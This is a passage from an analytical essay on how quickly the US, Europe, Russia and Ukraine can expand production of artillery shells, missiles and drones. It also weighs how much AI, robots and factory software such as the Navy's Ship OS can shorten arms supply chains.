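The Mesquite plant failed because the Army tried to save time. When it ordered the plant in November 2022, the Army accepted an offer from General Dynamics to adapt available machinery designed for an older, slightly shorter shell, rather than wait for machinery designed for its current shell, the M795. Army officials called this a "high-risk, high-reward" opportunity. They awarded the work without competition, partly because the company had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years. The highly automated plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one shell body that met the specification. General Dynamics is replacing the machinery and, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites, investing $200 million of its own money.

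In terms of Scherer's model of parallel research projects, the Army pursued one uncertain approach when it could have pursued two. Also ordering some new M795 machinery would have cost more in 2022, but that machinery might well have been producing shells by 2026.

The Army also misjudged where the next shortage would be. On the day Mesquite opened, an official told the defence publisher Janes that explosives and propellants were still a challenge, according to Roaten in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. A year later, an Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials in general, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. Explosives may limit production again if the shell bodies arrive. Another new filling complex, in Iowa, has a $635 million budget and will probably take four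 years from its August 2025 contract, according to Demarest (2025) in *Army kickstarts plans for huge artillery ammo factory in Iowa*.

### Shells in Europe and Russia

In March 2023 the governments of the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they had sent only about half by the deadline. OSW's *ASAP* (2023) describes a law that came into force that July and subsidised the makers of ammunition, missiles and their components. European output has clearly risen since then. The European Commission said the industry would have the capacity to make 1.4 million to 1.7 million shells a year by the end of 2024, but *Why the EU Fails to Deliver on Arms Pledges to Ukraine* (Šotová, Barca and Flis, 2024) reports an estimate by journalists from several countries that actual output was 600,000 at most.

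The same doubt applies to more recent figures. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, put production at more than two million a year in February 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita had expected Europe to reach that number only in 2027, as summarised in Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025).

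This affects Denain and Rivière's estimate that the war raised the annual multiplier for American and European shell production from about 1.0 to 1.7. Europe made roughly 300,000 shells in 2022, and the United States was making about 170,000 a year. If Europe reached two million in 2025 and the United States 480,000, the average annual multiplier over the three years is 1.74, close to their figure. If the journalists' number for 2024 is right, the multiplier for the first two years was only about 1.5. The true multiplier is probably between the two, and the multiplier for the United States alone was much lower.

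Germany's Rheinmetall, Europe's largest shell maker, has expanded faster than the American plants. Its chief executive, Armin Papperger, says that annual production rose from 70,000 shells to 1.1 million, according to Portal Obronny. The company built a new plant at Unterlüß in northern Germany in 15 months and opened it in August 2025. The plant should make 140,000 shells in 2026 and reach its full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. Even this quick project will take about three years from the start of construction to full output. By contrast, a Rheinmetall plant in Ukraine faces closure after more than two and a half years without making a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

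Shortages of explosives have also limited Europe's shell production. UNITED24 Media's *Europe’s artillery production skyrockets* lists TNT, RDX (a stronger explosive) and nitrocellulose (the basis of propellant) as bottlenecks, though suppliers of all three are expanding. By late 2026 demand had also become a problem. In November Rheinmetall lowered its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* reports that new orders for the company's weapons and ammunition division were 6 per cent below the previous year's, and that the company expected customers to be slow to accept finished lots. The forecast in Rzeczpospolita had Europe making more shells than it needs by the early 2030s, which gives companies reason to hesitate before building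 more plants.

Russia expanded production earlier. Estonian intelligence estimates that it made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2021, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian shell production reaches 7 million annually, 17 times pre-invasion levels*. Output roughly doubled every year. This growth rate is more informative than the totals, which aren't comparable with Western ones because they include cheaper ammunition than 155 mm shells. In 2022 and 2023 output rose mainly because factories put idle capacity back to work, and large investments came later, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. Russia had kept old production lines that Western governments would have closed, which gave it the same kind of start that idle factories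 gave the United States in 1940.

### Missiles after the Iran war

Missiles have more parts than shells and much longer lead times. During its 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026, the United States used about half its Patriot and THAAD interceptors and about a third of its Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American forces had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, before the war and fired 1,060 to 1,430 of them, according to Small Wars Journal. TWZ's *Severity of America’s depleted advanced weapons stockpiles detailed in new report* says they also fired 190 to 290 of about 400 THAAD interceptors. All of these figures are estimates because the real stocks are secret.

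In April 2026 CSIS estimated that it would take one to four years to replace seven important types of missile (reported in Fortune, 2026). A month later, Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* gave separate estimates for each type. Tomahawk, THAAD and Patriot stocks would take three years or more to recover, but stocks of the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, would take only several months to a year. American forces fired more than 1,100 JASSMs, but stocks can recover sooner because the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade and the factory was already running at its maximum rate. By contrast, the Pentagon had ordered an average of just 86 Tomahawks a year and used more than a thousand in the war.

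The Patriot estimate can be checked against production figures. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year and half go to allies, so the United States gets about 325. At that rate, replacing the ones it fired would take about 3.3 to 4.4 years. It could recover faster by taking the allies' share, and it has already moved its own THAAD deliveries ahead of theirs, but each interceptor gained this way means one fewer for an ally.

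Park also explains why new money takes so long to turn into missiles. The Pentagon first has to negotiate a contract, which takes about six months for the JASSMs in its 2027 budget. The first missile arrives 36 months after that and the last one 11 months later, 53 months in total. The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawks in the same budget, nine times its usual number, and the first will arrive in March 2030. For the most critical types, the manufacturing lead time alone is 25 to 51 months, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*.

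In response, the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin seven-year contracts worth $35.3 billion for THAAD interceptors in June and $58.6 billion for PAC-3s in July, and gave RTX, Raytheon's parent company, $22.9 billion for Tomahawks, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon ramps up munitions output amid depleted stockpiles from Iran war*. Long contracts give suppliers a reason to build plants that a one-year order would not pay for. CSIS reports that the Pentagon expects annual capacity to rise from about 600 to 2,000 PAC-3s by 2030 and from 96 to 400 THAADs. RTX plans to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year.

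If PAC-3 output grows from 600 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, it multiplies by (2,000/600)<sup>1/4</sup>, or 1.35, each year and doubles every 28 months. At that rate, the factory would make about 210 more interceptors in 2027 than in 2026, less than a fifth of the number that American forces fired in 39 days. Output may also stay below capacity, as it has for shells.

### Rocket motors

Solid rocket motors are the biggest constraint on PAC-3 production, according to Gulf News. Final assembly probably limits output less. Park says the existing plant and tooling could support 2,000 missiles a year if Lockheed hired staff for more shifts and its suppliers kept up.

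A solid rocket motor is a case full of propellant, a mixture of fuel and oxidiser in a rubbery binder. Workers mix the ingredients by remote control, pour them into the case and leave them to harden for days. They then X-ray the motor, because a crack can make the propellant burn too fast and burst the case. The buildings have to stand far apart in case one explodes, so a maker can't simply add another production line to an existing building. A single American company has long supplied nearly all the ammonium perchlorate, the usual oxidiser. A new motor also has to pass qualification, the tests and approvals a buyer requires before accepting a part. The maker fires motors on a test stand in extreme heat and cold, then tests them in the missile.

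Two companies, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, dominate the American market for rocket motors. Northrop has become the second supplier of motors for the PAC-3, a Patriot interceptor. L3Harris is spending more than $1 billion on a site in Virginia, and the Pentagon has committed another $1 billion to L3Harris's missile business. Anduril opened a motor plant in Mississippi in 2025 and expects to make up to 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026, according to CSIS. But a motor for a small missile won't fit a Patriot, so a new maker may take years to relieve a shortage of a particular type of motor.

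Expanding only motor production would soon cause a shortage of seekers. Lockheed is therefore placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple PAC-3 seeker output, and in August 2026 it brought in General Motors to make housings. This is the right approach according to the formula above, because the lead times run at the same time.

The CSIS study was more optimistic about the industry as a whole. It found that about 10,000 new firms had entered the American defence market in two years, and that contract spending on munitions had risen by 330 per cent since 2010. Its co-author Jerry McGinn said that "the trends are moving in the right direction", according to Peck (2026), in *US industrial base is becoming stronger for wartime production, study finds*. Most of this progress is in money, firms and contracts, which are needed for output but don't guarantee it. The study warns that plans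 are not results and that the cheaper missiles the Pentagon wants are not yet in production. There is some evidence that output is rising too. RTX says it makes over 90 per cent more critical munitions than a year ago, which would be a multiplier of about 1.9, though the figure is the company's own and starts from a low base for some missiles.

### Drones in Ukraine, Russia and the United States

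Small attack drones grew much faster than shells or missiles. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive and sends video to its pilot's goggles. In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers and a handful of companies built a few thousand. Official statements and intelligence estimates give the following totals for later years:

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
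|---|---|---|
| 2023 | more than 300,000 | about 140,000 |
| 2024 | about 2.2 million | more than 1.5 million |
| 2025 | about 4 million | 2 million FPV drones planned |

Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and they count different things. The Ukrainian figures cover drones of all types made by Ukrainian companies. The Russian figures for 2023 and 2024 are Vladimir Putin's totals for deliveries to the army, and the 2025 figure is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of Russian plans. Still, the rough pattern is believable. Output in both countries grew at least sevenfold in 2024 and much more slowly in 2025, when Ukraine's rose by a factor of about 1.8. Ukrainian officials planned to make more than 7 million drones in 2026, which would be nearly the same rate of growth. Russia has put more effort into long-range drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr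 Syrskyi, said early in 2026 that Russia was making about 400 of these a day and wanted to reach 1,000.

Denain and Rivière estimate a far smaller acceleration, from an annual multiplier of 1.11 before the war to 1.32 after it began. Their figure is for world output and probably includes civilian drones. They label it FPV production, but the number of FPV drones went from thousands to millions within a few years, which is much faster growth than 1.32 a year. They put world production of all drones at about 16 million in 2025, so even a very steep rise in Ukraine changes the total only moderately. The 1.32 multiplier would therefore greatly underestimate how fast a country at war can expand drone production.

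Ukrainian drone makers could grow this fast because they needed neither large factories nor special parts. An FPV drone consists of a frame, four motors with propellers, a few circuit boards, a camera, a radio and a battery. Chinese firms already made these parts in huge numbers for hobbyists. A workshop with soldering irons and 3D printers could start making drones within weeks, and by 2025 Ukraine had several hundred drone makers. If one failed, the others kept going, whereas the failure at Mesquite removed 30 per cent of the Army's planned shell bodies.

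A simple design is also easy to change. When Russian jammers blocked the radio frequencies that a drone used, its makers could switch to others within weeks, and many later replaced the radio link with a long optical fibre that can't be jammed. A workshop can try a new drone at the front and stop making it if pilots complain. A Patriot maker can't change its designs this quickly, because a change to one part may require months of new tests. Frequent redesign also makes stocks of old parts lose their value and forces workers to relearn some steps. The switch to fibre created a new shortage, because most of the fibre comes from China.

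The United States makes far fewer small drones than Ukraine. In November 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that the Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to field about 300,000 by the end of 2027, according to CSIS. Ukraine made about that many every month in 2025. The program's budget allows roughly $3,700 per drone, while a basic Ukrainian FPV drone costs about $400 to $500, though part of the $1.1 billion may go to other things and the American models may be more capable.

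### Why the growth rates differ

The complexity of a product matters partly because each extra part could run short. If a missile depends on 100 suppliers, and each has a 99 per cent chance of expanding on time, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a drone with ten suppliers. This calculation assumes that suppliers fail independently. In practice they often fail for a common reason, so it is too pessimistic for missiles. Complexity also doesn't fully explain how fast output grows. A shell is much simpler than a missile, but American shell output has grown more slowly than the Pentagon now expects missile output to grow. Whether civilian industry already makes the parts seems to matter more. The hobby trade had millions of small motors ready to ship for drones, but only the arms industry needs forged shell bodies or Patriot motors.

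Stable orders matter most where capacity is expensive. After the Cold War the number of large American arms contractors fell from 51 to five, according to *The Pentagon wants industry to transform again to meet demand* (Robertson, 2024), and those that remained had little reason to pay for idle plants. In a 2026 survey reported by NTSA, an American trade association, 48 per cent of private-sector respondents named unclear demand as a pressing issue and 66 per cent named slow procurement. European governments also ordered too little, as Kubilius complained in the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. A decade of steady orders allowed the JASSM factory to replace wartime losses of the missile quickly. But a lack of orders does not explain the problems at the Mesquite plant, which had both money and a customer. Ukrainian workshops often had only short contracts,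 and their owners said they could make more drones than the state could afford, but buying a few 3D printers is much less risky than building a forge.

There is less evidence that a shortage of workers explains the gap. Missile makers need people with rare skills and security clearances, while a new worker can learn to assemble an FPV drone in days or weeks. But the inspectors blamed the missing shell bodies mainly on machinery. More automation would not have solved that problem at Mesquite, which was already highly automated. Ukraine's drone makers also relied heavily on hand assembly during their fastest growth.

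Much of the difference between American and Ukrainian drones comes from foreign parts, because the two products are otherwise similar. American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese components, so its suppliers have to use scarcer and more expensive ones. The rule guards against supply cutoffs like the one in October 2024, when China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for months.

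Ukraine accepted this danger in return for speed, and has since tried to reduce it. In March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. But motor makers still need magnets, and China makes over 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to CSIS. Four million quadcopters need 16 million motors, each with a ring of these magnets. The United States raised its output of rare-earth compounds and metals from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, but it will need several more years to build enough plants to turn them into magnets. If China stopped all sales, drone makers in both countries could draw on their stocks and buy through intermediaries for a while. After that, the supply of magnets would limit their output, however many workshops they had.

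## Automating factories and supply chains

A faster assembly robot does not increase a drone factory's output while the factory is waiting for magnets. Similarly, automation shortens lead time only at the steps it reaches, and many steps in production happen outside the factory.

### Where the months go

Engineers design a new part, toolmakers prepare moulds and fixtures, purchasing staff find suppliers, and the buyer qualifies the result. The factory then makes the part in quantity, and a carrier delivers it. The table splits a hypothetical 36-month order for a missile housing into these steps.

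| Step | Months | What AI or robots can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | draft parts, run simulations, check drawings | prototypes and physical tests |
| Tooling | 8 | design moulds, program machines, simulate the line | cutting, delivering and trying out the tools |
| Finding suppliers | 3 | search catalogues, compare bids, draft contracts | waiting for a supplier with free capacity |
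| Qualification | 7 | plan tests, inspect parts, prepare documents | running the tests, the buyer's decision |
| Production | 6 | load machines, weld, move and inspect parts | machine time, hardening, missing parts |
| Transport | 2 | plan routes, fill in forms | the journey |

Software helps most in the first two steps. GM, Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz simulate whole factories with Nvidia's Omniverse software to look for improvements, according to Sexton's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (2025). If two robot arms collide in a simulation, an engineer can move one in minutes, while the same correction on the factory floor might take weeks. Better design tools don't necessarily make a product available much sooner, though. The US Navy is exploring AI-assisted design for its next attack submarine but doesn't expect to buy the first one before 2040, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super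 Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*.

Ordinary software is enough to remove some delays. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, staff used to enter shipping data by hand, and material stayed in the yard until the forms were ready. They bought a commercial program that many private firms already used. Procurement rules nearly delayed the purchase by several months, but the staff found an existing contract they could use, according to *Technological Advantage from Deckplate to Deployment*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

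If automation makes a share *p* of the total time *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole chain speeds up by:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In the illustrative order, design and tooling take 18 of the 36 months, so *p* is 0.5. If AI makes both steps four times faster, together they take 4.5 months and the whole order takes 22.5 months, a 1.6-fold speed-up. Even if design and tooling were instant, the order would still take 18 months.

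Once design and tooling are four times faster, doubling their speed again would save only another 2.25 months, while halving qualification time would save 3.5 months. A government that had already bought good design software would therefore do better to pay for more test ranges and inspectors.

The formula applies to sequential steps and doesn't account for mistakes. Suppose a hasty design raises the chance of failing qualification from 10 to 40 per cent, and each failure means repeating the seven months of tests once. The expected delay would grow by 2.1 months, cancelling nearly all the benefit of going from a fourfold to an eightfold speedup.

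The formula can also understate the gain inside a factory, because parts spend much of their time waiting for a machine. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random processing times, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average processing time, where *ρ* is the share of time the machine is busy. If the machine is busy 95 per cent of the time, a part waits on average as long as 19 jobs take. If the machine becomes 10 per cent faster and orders stay the same, it is busy 86 per cent of the time and the wait falls by about 70 per cent. In a mobilisation, though, the buyer would probably use the free capacity for more orders. Output would then rise by up to 10 per cent and the long queue would return.

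### Where the robots are

China installed about nine times as many industrial robots in 2025 as the United States, the second-largest market. The installation figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the last column comes from its *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
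|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | more than 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

Industrial robot installations in the European Union fell 11 per cent, as Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. In China, the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries together took 72 per cent of the new robots. Car plants bought 38 per cent more robots than the year before, and metal and machinery firms bought 44 per cent more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

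The last column depends heavily on how statisticians count workers. In 2024 the federation ranked China third, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees. It now ranks China 19th, with 193, although China has added hundreds of thousands of robots since. The new figure uses China's national economic census, which evidently counts far more people in manufacturing. The growth rate is more informative. China's density rose 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or about 20 per cent a year.

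IFR expects annual robot installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate, they would take ten years to double. A country that needed capacity sooner could also redirect robots it already has. China's factories have around 2 million, according to IFR. A robot arm that welds car doors can weld other things, but it needs a new program, new fixtures and often a new tool, and the engineers who provide these would be scarce in an emergency.

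### Factories without workers

A few factories run for long periods with nobody on the line, some in the dark. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, has sections that can run unattended for up to a month. In 2012, Philips used 128 robot arms to assemble electric shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands, with a few dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can make ten million phones a year with hardly any production staff. All of these plants still depend on technicians and engineers.

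Shavers and phones have small, mostly rigid parts, and their makers produce the same model in very large numbers. Suppose that removing the last workers from a line costs $10 million in engineering and saves $5 per unit. The investment pays for itself after two million units, which Xiaomi's factory could make in about ten weeks. A plant that makes 600 missiles a year would need more than three years to recover the same sum, even if it saved $5,000 on each missile.

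Unattended machines also have to be extremely reliable. If a product goes through 100 automatic steps, and each step jams once in 10,000 cycles, about one product in 100 jams somewhere. On a line that finishes a product every six seconds, someone has to clear a jam about every ten minutes. Engineers can reduce jams over several years if the product's design stays the same, but a redesign may bring new ones.

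Cars are a harder case because cables and trim bend when a robot grips them. In *Car factory with only robots building cars could open by 2030*, Smy cites an analyst at the research firm Gartner who says that carmakers have fully automated every step except installing wiring harnesses and interior parts. Another Gartner analyst expects the first car plant without production workers by about the end of the decade. But in 2018, after machinery held up production of the Model 3, Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had automated too much.

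The failure at Mesquite shows that machinery must suit the exact model of shell being made, even though artillery shells look ideal for this kind of automation because they are rigid, simple and identical.

### What happened when American factories adopted AI

The most detailed evidence on AI in factories comes from a compulsory US Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it for a small part of their work. Managers most often named cost as the obstacle, followed by the lack of a suitable use.

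*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures AI use with an index that combines survey answers about tasks, such as scheduling and quality control, and technologies, such as machine vision. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants.

That comparison may understate the damage if well-run plants adopt AI more readily. To correct for this, the economists used differences in adoption linked to whether a plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, which they treated as unrelated to how well the plant ran. The estimated loss was then about 44 per cent, but it applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise and would not have done so otherwise, roughly 3 per cent of the sample. These plants were much less likely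 than the average plant to have highly digitised information or to share a site with their company's headquarters.

The larger number is open to doubt because a manager who had never considered AI might not have listed expertise as an obstacle, and such plants could be unproductive for other reasons. A check on small-batch workshops and single-plant firms partly answers this objection. There, the manager's answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity. The abstract of an earlier Census Bureau version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence", but the December 2025 abstract no longer contains that phrase.

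The economists also compared each firm in a separate set of about 55,000 manufacturers with its own past. Between 2012 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a performance loss of around 2 per cent. This estimate is probably the better guide for a typical firm, though errors in measuring AI use would make it too small.

After early losses, firms that used AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent employment growth from 2017 to 2021, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. Leaving out the firms that closed makes the recovery look better than it was, and the data do not show how many years an adopter needs to break even.

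Most of the loss occurred in plants at least 25 years old. In those plants, about half of the loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, such as making sure everyone on the floor knew the production targets. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, and plants bought more robots and cut staff. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow lost less. Workshops that make small batches may have too little repeated data for AI to learn from.

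This is a problem for a government that wants AI in its arms plants during a crisis, because many of those plants are old and make small batches. The Army's shell plant at Scranton has operated since the 1950s. If it followed the pattern of other old plants, a hurried AI programme could reduce output just when the Army needed more. It is safer to start on new production lines or in quiet periods. The survey predates ChatGPT, and newer systems may be easier to install because a technician can question them in plain language, but someone still has to reorganise the work around them.

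### Forecasts, purchasing and supplier search

Forecasting is one of the few supply-chain tasks with independent tests. In the M5 competition of 2020, more than 5,000 teams predicted four weeks of sales at Walmart stores. The winner's machine-learning method was about 22 per cent more accurate than the best standard statistical method, but fewer than one team in ten beat that standard method.

Better demand forecasts let a shop keep less spare stock and run out less often. They help a weapons maker less, because a war produces orders unlike anything in the sales records. In 2021, no model trained on past purchases would have predicted the demand for shells in 2023.

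Software can help more by tracing what a known order requires, so that a buyer can find every shortage at the start and expand the supply of all the scarce inputs at once. AI systems could look for shortages by reading contracts, drawings and parts lists from hundreds of firms, as planners did by hand under the Controlled Materials Plan. This information is hard to get. The Pentagon relies on more than 200,000 suppliers, and GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's main procurement database contains little information about where they make their goods. A subcontractor may also refuse to tell a customer how little spare capacity it has.

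In a Walmart pilot with 89 suppliers, a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated terms for goods that Walmart uses itself, such as shop equipment. It reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved about 1.5 per cent. Walmart managers co-wrote the account of the trial, so it is not independent. The chatbot dealt with suppliers too small for Walmart's buyers to spend time on, which is a different task from buying Patriot rocket motors, where the buyer has two or three possible sellers and already knows all of them.

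Supplier search is more promising for ordinary parts. If a pump maker needs a new bronze casting, a search system might find 40 foundries instead of the six the pump maker's buyers know, and compare each foundry's machines with the drawing of the part. The pump maker still has to qualify the foundry it chooses. In the 36-month example, instant supplier search would save three months, or 8 per cent.

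### The US Navy's shipbuilding software

Ship OS is the largest public test of such software in arms production. The Navy announced $448 million for it in December 2025, initially for the yards and suppliers that build and repair submarines, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). The data company Palantir provides the software. Shipyards keep their existing systems, and Ship OS collects data from them so managers can see production in one place, as *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) explains. Keel, which makes metal parts for the nuclear navy, is among the first suppliers to install it, and the programme is due to reach more than 100 suppliers.

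The U.S. Navy reports that in pilot projects, the shipbuilder Electric Boat cut the work of planning a submarine schedule from 160 hours to under ten minutes, and Portsmouth Naval Shipyard cut material reviews from weeks to less than an hour. The planning pilot saved about a month of one planner's time, but this did not finish the submarine any sooner if welders kept working during the planning. The faster reviews could matter more, since a job may have to stop until someone decides whether it can use a piece of metal.

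Pilots of the Navy's Ship OS programme saved hundreds of hours of labour, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*. Submarine construction took nearly 29 million hours in 2026. If an hour costs the Navy $100, Ship OS has to save about 4.5 million hours to repay its budget, or 3 per cent of the hours worked over five years. The programme could save that much without spectacular results. It could also justify its cost by achieving its main purpose, delivering submarines earlier.

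The Navy reduced submarine maintenance delays by 40 per cent and received or got back ten submarines in twelve months, as Gossrow (2026) reports in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from software. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who oversees submarine programmes, credited much of it to earlier spending on spare parts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26*.

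Even the timing is unclear, because two trade publications printed different numbers from the same speech. Breaking Defense reported that delays held at about 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 and 2025, then fell to 780 in 2026. Naval News reported that they fell to 800 in 2025 and about 500 in 2026. The Naval News figures look like the Breaking Defense figures shifted a year earlier. If Naval News is right, most of the improvement came before the Navy announced Ship OS, since fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.

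Shipyards have also added labour, with submarine construction hours rising by about a third in 2026, from 22 million. HII, which builds submarines in Virginia, reported 14 per cent more throughput in its yards in 2025 and plans to go faster through better staffing, new facilities and work at other sites, according to Defense Daily's *HII Executive Outlines Its Shipbuilding Acceleration Strategy*.

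As the Navy extends Ship OS to more suppliers, it could measure the software's effect on delivery times by choosing the order by lottery and comparing suppliers that have it with those still waiting.

### Arms factories built around software

Several American companies want to go further and design the factory around the software. Hadrian, a Californian firm, machines metal parts for the aerospace and defence industries. Its software plans the cutting and inspection, and the company says it can train a newcomer to run its machines in about 30 days. It raised $260 million in 2025, partly for a large plant in Arizona.

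Divergent, also in California, prints metal structures from powder and has robots join them without the usual fixtures. It has supplied parts for expensive sports cars from Aston Martin, Bugatti and McLaren, and now also works for arms makers. The car parts show the method can satisfy demanding customers, though at volumes of hundreds or a few thousand cars.

In January 2025, Anduril announced a much bigger plant, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, with a planned area of five million square feet. The company says it will make tens of thousands of drones and other autonomous weapons a year. Anduril planned to start production in July 2026, so by late 2026 the plant had not run long enough to test that claim.

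In October 2026 Anduril announced a second plant, Arsenal-2, near Baltimore. The plant is meant to help build attack submarines, Harper (2026) reports in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*. Anduril has committed $3.7 billion of private money, and the Navy has added a contract worth up to $2.9 billion that pays for demonstrated production, according to Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*. Shephard concludes that Anduril carries most of the risk. But the government will also own about 40 per cent of the yard, Williams (2026) reports in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*. If the project fails, taxpayers could lose whatever they paid for that share.

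Paying for finished output is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. All three companies are private and need not publish audited production figures, and most claims about their speed come from them or their investors. A buyer could test those claims by sending the same new drawing to one of these factories and to a conventional workshop. The buyer should count the days until each has delivered 100 parts that pass inspection, rather than stopping at the first.

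### Approving a design once

The most ambitious proposal is to make factories interchangeable, so that any of them can build any design. In *Building an Arsenal That Survives the Tenth Salvo*, Kevin Czinger, the founder of Divergent, argues that a factory equipped for one weapon is a bet on demand for that weapon, and that a few huge plants are easy targets in a war (Czinger, 2026). He wants a network of factories that share a catalogue of digital designs, so that if an enemy destroyed one factory, the others could take over its work.

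This would save time only if a certified design stayed certified when its file was sent to another factory. At present, a part may have to be qualified again when production moves. Suppose the Pentagon wants each of ten factories to be able to make any of 50 parts. Approving each part separately at each factory would take 500 approvals. Approving each design once and each factory once would take only 60, and adding an eleventh factory would take one more approval instead of 50.

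Czinger also wants the Pentagon to use more common components, give credit for flexible capacity when it awards contracts, and let allies' factories join the network. The government would own the technical standard, and no company would be the only provider. He discloses a direct commercial interest, which he says is greatest in his proposals that the government own the standard, reward flexible capacity and fund the network. Divergent would be an obvious candidate for that funding, but his argument about repeated approvals holds regardless of his commercial interest.

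His example of a part that many machines can make is a fuel nozzle tip that GE prints for jet engines. GE has made more than 100,000 on dozens of machines, which is good evidence that printing can work in volume. But those machines are all in one GE plant, where GE controls the powder, the settings and the inspection. A network of rival firms would find it harder to control all three.

A laser prints a metal part by melting powder layer by layer. Small differences in the powder, the gas in the chamber or the laser's power can leave pores that weaken the part even if its shape is correct. A new factory therefore has to prove that its machines run within set limits and make good parts repeatedly. If the design file included those limits, and each batch came with test pieces for inspectors to break, the buyer might safely skip many of the tests on the part itself.

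Lighter rules would suit some weapons better than others. A cruise missile flies once, so its frame doesn't need the fatigue life of an airliner's wing. But a missile carried under an aircraft for hundreds of hours has to withstand a lot of vibration before launch. An error or act of sabotage in a shared file could also reach every factory in the network.

### Materials and machines

Interchangeable factories would leave most of a missile's supply chain unchanged. They could make frames, housings and brackets, but not seekers or solid rocket motors. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2025, "You can't AI your way out of material deficiency", a line Czinger himself quotes.

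The flexible factories need machines too. If a housing takes 40 hours to print and each printer runs for 6,000 hours a year, making 2,000 housings a year requires about 13 printers. Doing the same for hundreds of parts would require thousands of large printers. The industry has never had to make so many at once, so buyers would probably have to wait, as American factories waited for machine tools in the Second World War.

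Flexible machines also take longer than dedicated ones to fill large orders. Suppose a printing plant can start making 100 missile housings a month immediately, while a casting plant needs six months to prepare its moulds and then makes 1,000 a month. The casting plant's total output passes the printing plant's less than three weeks after casting begins. In an emergency, the buyer should order from both. The printed housings keep missile production going during the first six months, and they may reveal design faults before the toolmakers finish expensive moulds. However, both versions would have to pass qualification, which adds work to what is often already the slowest step.

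### More generations, smaller bets

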